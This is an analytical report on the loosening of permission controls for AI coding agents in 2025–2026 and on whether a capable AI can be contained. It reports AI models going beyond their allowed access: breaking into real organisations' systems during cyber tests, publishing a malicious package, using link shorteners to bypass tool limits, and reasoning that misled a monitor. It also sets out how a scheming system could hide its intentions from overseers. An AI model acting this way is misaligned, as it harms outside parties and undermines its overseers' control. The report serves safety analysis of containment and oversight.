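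Approval prompts often interrupt people, who approve most of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives an approval rate of 97% in Claude Code, compared with the 93% Anthropic reported in May. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, but people often reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

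Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding tasks. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers knew they were in a test environment, so programmers protecting their own projects may be more careful. But the testers' awareness doesn't easily explain why the refusal rate fell during a session, whereas approval fatigue would.

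Many people get rid of the permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a standing rule approving some shell commands, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says that 5% allow any command. Another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which has nearly the same effect because the agent can write a program to do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

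These shares are far higher than the 2.5% that Kapner and colleagues found in public code, but public code leaves out permissions that programmers grant on their own machines. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether its 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules. Even if they are shares only of those who wrote rules, about a quarter of users had a rule this broad.

OpenAI saw the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a "sizable minority" let Codex run every command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. They argue that strict limits create this danger by frustrating people. If users respond to a strict limit by switching it off, a looser one that they leave on will protect them better. This is a strong argument for some loosening, and both companies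 acted on it.

### A classifier takes over the approvals

Anthropic's solution was auto mode, in which a classifier decides on actions that used to need a person's approval. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit the project without a check. For most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, a fast first stage flags suspicious ones and a slower second stage reviews those. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so they can't mislead it. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

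In Anthropic's tests, the classifier caught about 83% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude had tried to help by doing more than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 70% to 90%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The classifier mistakenly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

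In the later experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the human testers did. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, and allowed only six that a tester had refused. But Anthropic accepts that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully, and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

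Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, using only those its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, its percentage would be lower without the mode being any safer.

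Auto mode can tighten or loosen the limits, depending on how someone worked before. It adds a safeguard for users who had switched off permission checks, and it ignores standing rules broad enough to let the agent run anything. Users who had reviewed the agent's actions carefully lose a safeguard, because the agent keeps the same access but people supervise it less closely. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

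OpenAI's version, Auto-review, keeps a sandbox around most of the agent's work, while Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Trębacz and colleagues give an example of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside Auto-review's sandbox. A second AI agent reviewed the other 720 and denied seven, and only three had to wait for a person. The 713 it approved ran outside the sandbox without a person seeing them first. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled the reviewing agent, and that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless.

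In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that a classifier is better than constant prompts, but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He would like independent confirmation of Anthropic's results against prompt injection. He also doubts that any classifier could catch a malicious software package disguised as a normal step in testing a project. He sees this as a reason to work harder on keeping dangerous tools and data away from agents.

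### New options and new defaults

Vendors can widen an agent's access by adding an option or by changing the default. The table separates the two.

| Date | Change | For users who changed no settings |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI launches Codex in its cloud | No internet access during a task |
| June 2025 | Codex users can switch on internet access | Still no internet access |
| April and August 2025 | Anthropic, then OpenAI, adds a ready-made Google Calendar connector to its chatbot | No access until they link a calendar |
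| April 2026 | OpenAI adds Auto-review to Codex | Approval requests still go to the user |
| August 2026 | Anthropic makes auto mode the default in Claude Code on its paid individual and team plans | A classifier decides |
| October 2026 | Anthropic announces the same default for most Claude apps on those plans | A classifier decides |

Codex's ban on internet access lasted 18 days. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), dated 16 May, presented the ban as part of the agent's secure design, and an update on 3 June let users lift it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that day that access was off by default, as it still is, and that there were "complex tradeoffs" (quoted in Willison, *Codex agent internet access*, 2025).

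When the internet access control disappeared from their accounts, several users complained in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Codex missing internet access controls*. Their complaints show how quickly users come to treat a new permission as part of the product, though a few forum posts can't show how many people use internet access.

Connectors now also give chatbots access to the user's real calendar or files, which the code that claude.ai runs in its container does not. Developers wanted this access before vendors offered it. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) reports that someone published an unofficial Google Calendar connector on 5 December 2024, four months before Anthropic added one to claude.ai.

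Only the change to auto mode affected people who never adjusted their settings. It probably matters more than all of the new options because so many projects keep the default permissions.

### Cowork's agent moves out of its virtual machine

Anthropic loosened one hard limit to make a product more reliable. When Cowork's whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, Cowork was unusable if the machine failed to start, and Claude couldn't help the user find the fault. Anthropic therefore moved the agent's loop onto the user's computer. It says the move had "minimal security impact", because the virtual machine still controls which files and addresses the agent's code can reach.

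Moving the loop can be a safety measure. Microsoft separated its Azure agent's harness from the model's code to make the agent safer, but it put the harness in its own trusted environment. Cowork's loop now runs on the computer that holds the user's files, so a flaw in the loop could expose more than it would have in the original design.

Anthropic also moved local connectors out of the virtual machine. They were harder to audit inside it, and updates to the virtual machine could break the software they depended on. Some connectors couldn't run inside it because they had to work with other programs on the computer, such as a database. Anthropic now treats local connectors like any other software a user installs, and lets administrators decide which ones to allow.

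The virtual machine no longer limits what a local connector can read or contact, which probably weakened Cowork's isolation more than moving the loop did. Anthropic's judgement of "minimal" impact covered only the loop. If the retailer connected Cowork to its customer database through a local connector, the database account's permissions would have to limit what the connector could access.

### Access that grows with trust

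In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have rejected "out of hand" the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine, and the company says it makes its developers more productive. It reasons that better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, while refusing to use agents means giving up more as they become able to do the work of a person or a whole team.

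Anthropic also says the potential damage keeps growing as agents get more access. If failures become ten times rarer but the typical failure does 100 times as much damage, expected harm rises tenfold. Anthropic gives no figures for the damage, so outsiders can't tell whether the risk has gone up or down. It sometimes decides that the damage could be too great, which was its stated reason for not releasing a model called Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

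Experienced users of Claude Code switch approvals off about twice as often as beginners, though they also interrupt the agent in more turns (about 9%, compared with 5%). Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the top 0.1%) nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase was steady, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic thinks the likely causes include growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product.

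Some of this trust looks justified. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But success on hard tasks is weak evidence about rare, serious failures, which are the main reason for limiting access.

Under least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task needs, however capable the model is. A retailer's support agent, for example, doesn't need control of the whole warehouse, even if it could run it safely. Anthropic calls the gap between the autonomy models can handle and the autonomy they get a "deployment overhang", a term that makes unused autonomy sound like waste even when the task doesn't require it.

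### From reading to acting

Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, has the best data on how agents' tools have changed over time. Stein collected 177,436 tools from public MCP servers and had a language model sort them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it and "action" tools that change something. Stein used server downloads as a rough measure of use.

| Share of downloads | November 2024 | February 2026 |
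|---|---|---|
| Action tools, all servers | 27% | 65% |
| Action tools, registered companies' servers | 21% | 71% |
| General-purpose tools | 41% | 50% |

General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser, let an agent work in open-ended settings, and they drove most of the shift towards action. They also make agents harder to restrict. A deployer can predict what a tool for one company's booking system will do, but a browser can reach any booking system the user is logged in to. The number of servers with payment tools also rose, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

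Actual use may have shifted less than these figures suggest. A download shows that someone installed a server, not that an agent used it. Stein also counts each download as one use of every tool on the server, so a popular browser server with many tools for clicking and typing would raise the action share a lot, even if agents mostly used it to read web pages. Only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers had download figures, and about 90% of the downloads were for software development and other IT work.

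The starting point is also unusual because MCP was new in November 2024. Downloads rose from about 80,000 to 14 million between January 2025 and February 2026, and most of the later users were probably newcomers with different projects. The data can't show whether any company gave an existing agent write access it had previously withheld.

Stein's figures show that developers now routinely install tools that can change things. Companies that used to rely on an agent being unable to act must increasingly rely on a sandbox or the permissions of the agent's accounts.

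### Limits that got stricter

Companies often tighten limits after an accident. Replit separated its development databases from the live ones, Railway delayed deletions, and Anthropic stopped Cowork from uploading files to strangers' accounts. These changes hardly affect ordinary work, so users have little reason to resist them.

Anthropic has also accepted restrictions that require more resources. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security programme that began in early April 2026. The company set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams paused most new features.

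Most of that work came before any publicised accident. Anthropic started it because its models had become more capable and more attractive to attackers, and because its staff were using far more agents. At the end of July the company reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, after an outside evaluator's set-up mistake left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic then paused outside cyber security tests of unreleased models, along with some higher-risk training. When the tests resumed, it asked evaluators to run them without internet access by default.

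In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was closing off its clusters while also giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Both decisions could be sensible, because engineers can restart a service but can't take back stolen model weights. OpenAI also seems stricter about some limits than others. It lets an AI reviewer approve actions by its own staff's agents but, according to its *Running Codex safely*, doesn't give Codex open-ended internet access.

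### Erosion or adjustment?

Human approval of individual actions is clearly declining. Two major vendors have built replacements for it, and one has made its replacement the default. Much of the approval users lost was already a formality, though, since few testers in Anthropic's experiment noticed a dangerous command. The trend toward broader access also looks likely to last, because it makes agents more useful and vendors expect models to keep improving.

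The evidence doesn't show that hard limits have generally loosened. Codex has kept network access off by default, Cowork's isolation has weakened, and Anthropic's clusters have become more restricted. These cases may not be typical, because nobody has tracked sandboxes or read-only accounts in the same companies over several years.

It also matters whether anyone weighed the risk before loosening a limit. Anthropic tested auto mode at length before making it the default, although it mostly compared the classifier with inattentive reviewers, an easy standard to beat. Individual users rarely test anything before loosening a limit, and by mid-2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either switched off permission checks at some point or told the agent not to ask again about a shell command.

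A choice like that can outlast the task that prompted it. A programmer who approves a command to finish one job may still be allowing it months later, on a project where a mistake would do more harm. The retailer could avoid this by giving each new permission an end date, so that someone has to decide to renew it.

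## What does the practice show about whether a capable AI can be boxed?

Commercial practice suggests that isolation works when someone has checked that it is in place, but it gives little evidence about whether isolation would stop a model that tries hard to get out. During security tests in 2026, AI models broke into outside computer systems that nobody had meant them to access. In most of the known cases, the models were not isolated, because their operators had left an internet connection open or deliberately turned one on.

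### The debate before language models

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how a customer could use someone else's program without letting it pass the customer's data to anyone else. The program might hide the data in something it is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services. It might also use what Lampson called a covert channel, a route that nobody built for communication. For example, it could send a coded message by alternating between heavy and light use of a shared computer, which another program could read by measuring the slowdown. Forbidding the program to call any other program would confine it, but Lampson thought this impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can carry information.

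Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, was more worried about the people guarding the system. In the AI-box experiments, which began in 2002, Yudkowsky played the AI and a volunteer played a gatekeeper who could release it. They talked by text for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper could win simply by refusing. Yudkowsky won three of five games and kept the conversations secret. Five games with volunteers are weak evidence about how often persuasion works, but they show that someone who intends to refuse may still give in.

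Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, considered an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. They examined ways to isolate the machine, rules for the people who question it, and resetting it between questions so that it can't develop a long-term plan. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous, partly because it could manipulate people through its answers.

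*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) distinguishes boxing from stunting, which limits a system's intellect or the information it receives. A lightly stunted system may still be clever enough to get round its limits, and a heavily stunted one is no more useful than ordinary software. By Bostrom's definitions, withholding tools and network access is boxing, and withholding data is a mild form of stunting. Companies have less reason to limit the model's intellect, since they are paying for its ability. The classifiers that pass some of Claude Fable 5.1's cyber security requests to an older model come close to doing this.

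By 2017 some of the discussion had become more practical. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy proposed requirements for software in which researchers could safely study an AI. The software had to withstand cyberattacks from inside, leaks, and attempts to manipulate the researchers. The events of 2026 were closer to this kind of test laboratory than to the oracle.

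### Why a useful box can't be completely closed

The main argument against relying on a box is that a useful system needs an output channel, and a system with bad aims could cause harm by using that channel to influence what people do. A completely closed box is useless because nobody learns anything from the system inside. Narrowing the channel reduces the possible harm but usually makes the system less useful too.

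The size of the output channel roughly limits this influence. One yes-or-no answer allows only two outcomes, and the system's operator can prepare for both. Twenty such answers allow about a million combinations (2²⁰), too many for anyone to examine one by one, and a chatbot's reply of a few hundred words allows vastly more.

This argument shows a trade-off, but it doesn't prove that boxing can't work. Influence is much less dangerous if the keeper can check the output without trusting the system that produced it. For instance, ordinary software can check a formal mathematical proof, whoever wrote it. The furniture retailer can check a delivery date against the courier's records, but it would struggle to verify an agent's advice about which supplier to choose.

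The trade-off can also be mild when a task doesn't need the access that the box removes. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, let the agent do more work unattended. But unlike an oracle, a coding agent changes files and runs programs, so its operators accept a much wider output channel than earlier writers thought safe.

### Models that reached real systems in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of its own cyber security tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, out of 141,006 test runs, in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

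The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. A partner company, Irregular, had built the environments. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the data. The two affected organisations that Anthropic initially reached had not noticed the intrusions.

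In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

| Model | What it reached | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Outside organisations' systems | Broke in after it was unable to abort its task |
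| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with the same name as the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A security company's live database | Insisted that the internet was simulated and continued |
| Internal research model | One company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

Mythos 5 went furthest. It published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter the security company's database. Early in the run, it had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation.

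Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend. By September it was more critical of the models. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from its run, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be likely signs of real systems. During the run, the model had clearly acknowledged such signs in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

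The research model may have stopped by chance. When Anthropic reran parts of that exercise from the transcript, the model usually continued the attack.

Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. In August it admitted that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. The released versions of the models come with classifiers that block many cyber attacks, but Anthropic had left these off to measure what the models could do.

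The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately enabled internet access when testing Mythos 5, as was its standard practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

Less serious cases also occurred in other evaluations and in Anthropic's internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

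*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless ended live internet access for its internal evaluations. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), adds that the ban will last until Anthropic is confident that it can monitor and control its agents. It also says that one of the forms gave Philadelphia police false information about a murder.

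Anthropic controls the model, so it could have kept the network connection and relied on further training. Instead, it withheld network access, in the same month that it announced looser approval defaults for most of its apps. An evaluation can often run on stored web pages, but customers would notice immediately if a product lost access to live ones.

### Why three in 141,006 is not a failure rate

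The three incidents in 141,006 runs, about one in 47,000, happened in environments with an open connection, so this low rate can't be used to estimate how often a sealed environment fails.

The total covers runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have obtained internet access, but it doesn't separate runs with an open connection from runs behind a working barrier. If 1,000 of the runs were open and the rest were sealed, the six runs behind the three incidents would be 0.6% of the open ones, and the sealed ones would have no known failures. If only 60 were open, the rate among them would be 10%, but neither rate would measure the strength of a barrier.

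The incident count also includes only cases in which a model reached the internet and then broke into a real organisation's systems. A model that left the environment and read a harmless web page would not count, even though its isolation had failed just as completely.

The runs weren't independent. Four of the six used the same exercise and attacked the same company, and all the incidents came from one partner's environments. A single wrong setting can expose thousands of runs, so a record of many safe runs is weak evidence that the next environment will be safe. The initial count of incidents was also wrong, because it missed the fourth.

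To estimate a failure rate for sealed boxes, Anthropic would have to measure how often models succeeded in the runs where they tried to get through a working barrier. A run in which the model never tried provides almost no evidence about whether the barrier would have held.

### Four ways for a box to fail

A box can fail because nobody sealed it, the system does harm through a channel it is allowed to use, the system breaks out, or a person lets it out. Commercial deployments have often tested the first two. They have also tested whether people let systems out through carelessness, but they have hardly tested whether a system can break strong containment or persuade someone to release it.

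| Failure | Example | Evidence from commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| Never sealed | Claude's four incidents in Irregular's environments | Plenty, mostly from missing or wrong settings |
| Harmful use of a permitted channel | Mythos 5 in the UK institute's tests | Plenty, from hijacked agents and from mistakes |
| Broken wall | OpenAI's models in July 2026 | Little, because most agents have no reason to attack the wall |
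| Released by a person | Yudkowsky's gatekeepers | Some on inattentive people, almost none on persuasion |

Containment in ordinary products is often incomplete. IBM's penetration testers found two agent systems with no limits on outgoing traffic, and some coding agents run without their sandbox if it fails to start. These failures are embarrassing, but it is encouraging that a deployer can find them by testing the settings. They are not evidence that a capable model can defeat a barrier that is in place.

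Harm through a permitted channel is closest to what the older argument predicted. A keeper can close every accidental opening but must leave open the channel that makes the system useful. In Cowork, a commercial product, a hijacked agent could upload files through the approved connection to Anthropic. The UK institute's tests were a more extreme case, because an open internet connection let the model do almost anything online. Narrower tools help, but Claude's use of link shorteners shows that a model can sometimes do more with a tool than its designers intended.

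Most evidence about sandbox breaches comes from tests. Besides the OpenAI case, Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview got out of a restricted environment during an internal safety test, after researchers had told it to try. Anthropic also searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations run in its own sandbox software and found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach something outside. Models did exploit various misconfigurations, but no model compromised a system outside the sandbox.

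That search is the best sign in these accounts that a maintained barrier can hold against current models. However, Anthropic doesn't say how many of the models tried to break it, and automated monitors carried out the search. Commercial deployments provide even less evidence. If the retailer's support agent looks up orders for a year without escaping its container, there has probably never been a serious attempt to escape.

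Approval prompts have tested human gatekeepers on a large scale, but the agents were not asking to be released. Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, probably from inattention. Microsoft's agent once got a researcher to complete a login it needed. This is closer to Yudkowsky's game, but the researcher was helping with an ordinary task.

The closest case to a persuaded gatekeeper in 2026 involved a new software monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run. Anthropic found that the monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it was convinced by the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was at risk. Nothing suggests that Mythos 5 meant to deceive a monitor, and a system that did mean to would presumably be more convincing.

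### The case that boxing works when people check it

The 2026 incidents can be read as evidence that restrictions work if the people who maintain them check that they are in place and don't depend on any one of them. Claude had no barrier to break through in any of its four cases, and the UK institute had opened the connection on purpose.

Anthropic now asks outside evaluators who test pre-release models with reduced safeguards to use an environment that, by default, connects only to the model's API. The access keys should stay outside the environment, and evaluators should verify this setup before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for weaknesses in its sandbox and then try to escape, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. They should confirm that each exercise can be solved, because a model that can't finish its task may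 look for a solution elsewhere.

Containment also depends on the prompt. A model can follow the instruction "You should not access the internet" even if the connection is open. The July prompts instead falsely described the environment as having no internet access, so the models could mistake a real website for part of the simulation.

Anthropic has also added a classifier to its internal cyber evaluations to detect escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Extra layers like this can greatly reduce the risk of escape. If a containment barrier fails in one run in 1,000 and a monitor misses one escape in ten, both would fail in about one run in 10,000, provided the failures are independent.

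The layers of defence may not be independent. The reasoning that led Mythos 5 to continue its attack also misled the monitor that read it. Other layers did better when Anthropic tested them against the incidents. The new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. The classifiers behind auto mode would have blocked two. These tests used attacks Anthropic already knew, so the layers might do worse against an unfamiliar one.

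The OpenAI case is the strongest objection to the claim that a capable AI can be boxed. The models escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Checking the settings can't rule out such flaws, and a model that fails to escape in 1,000 trial attempts may succeed later, or a better model may replace it and escape. Layered defenses help because no single layer has to be perfect, but the operators have to notice a breach of the first layer while the second still holds.

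This reading is probably good enough for the furniture retailer, whose main dangers are a hijacked agent, a mistake and a forgotten setting. A support agent rarely gets a task that it can finish only by attacking its container, and the retailer can test whether blocked addresses are unreachable.

### The case that the models weren't trying

A more pessimistic reading is that boxes have held mainly because models seldom try to escape them. The best evidence comes from tests in which Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and recorded whether models used credentials or files from outside it. In results published in November, Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

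A weak sandbox can't explain the fall from 39% to 3.1%. The newer models were less prone to use what lay outside it, although they were at least as capable of doing so. This benefits anyone who uses them, but the improvement came from the model layer, so a deployer who saw few escapes would be wrong to credit the sandbox.

The remaining 3.1% matters if an agent often has such opportunities. With an independent 3.1% chance of taking each one, it would have about a 96% chance of taking at least one out of 100. The risk should be lower in ordinary work, because Anthropic built the scenarios to expose this behaviour. But suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

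A new model can behave worse than the one it replaces. Anthropic tested several models in simulated versions of the incidents, and Mythos 5 was the most likely to leave its sandbox or act against outsiders. In a re-creation of the capture-the-flag incident, it committed a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The sandbox therefore has to be strong enough to contain the worst-behaved model that will run in it.

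In these tests, instructions were a poor substitute for technical restrictions. Researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came just before a harmful action, and 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Many agents work for hundreds of turns after reading their instructions.

Training can make a model harder to contain without anyone intending it. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could cheat. In a simulation, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems to succeed at its tasks. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations. The flaws that allowed cheating came from real training runs or quality checks, so another developer could plausibly produce such a model by accident.

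Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty about the company's own assessments after the incidents were disclosed.

None of these models seems to have wanted to escape, although the older debate often assumed a boxed AI would. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that both companies' models appeared to stay focused on their assigned tasks. Anthropic found no goals beyond the exercise in its four incidents and no attempts to evade oversight. This is reassuring about the models' motives, but it also shows that a system with no wish to escape can still do damage outside its box when it meets an obstacle to its assigned goal.

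The maintenance reading fits most of the 2026 record, because most of the failures required no skill at breaking out. The pessimistic reading is the better guide to more capable models, since OpenAI's models got through a sealed environment just to finish a test. A company can accept both readings by treating the model's good behaviour as one more safeguard that might fail.

Neither reading is based on much evidence about systems that plan against the people containing them. Claude wrote out its reasoning and did not try to hide its actions, so investigators could reconstruct months later what it had done. A system planning an escape would have reason to behave well in tests, avoid attacks that are easy to detect, and keep its intentions out of anything a monitor might read. Its record in a commercial product could look the same as a harmless model's until it acted. It might not even need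 to break through its restrictions, because companies already give agents more access as they come to trust them.
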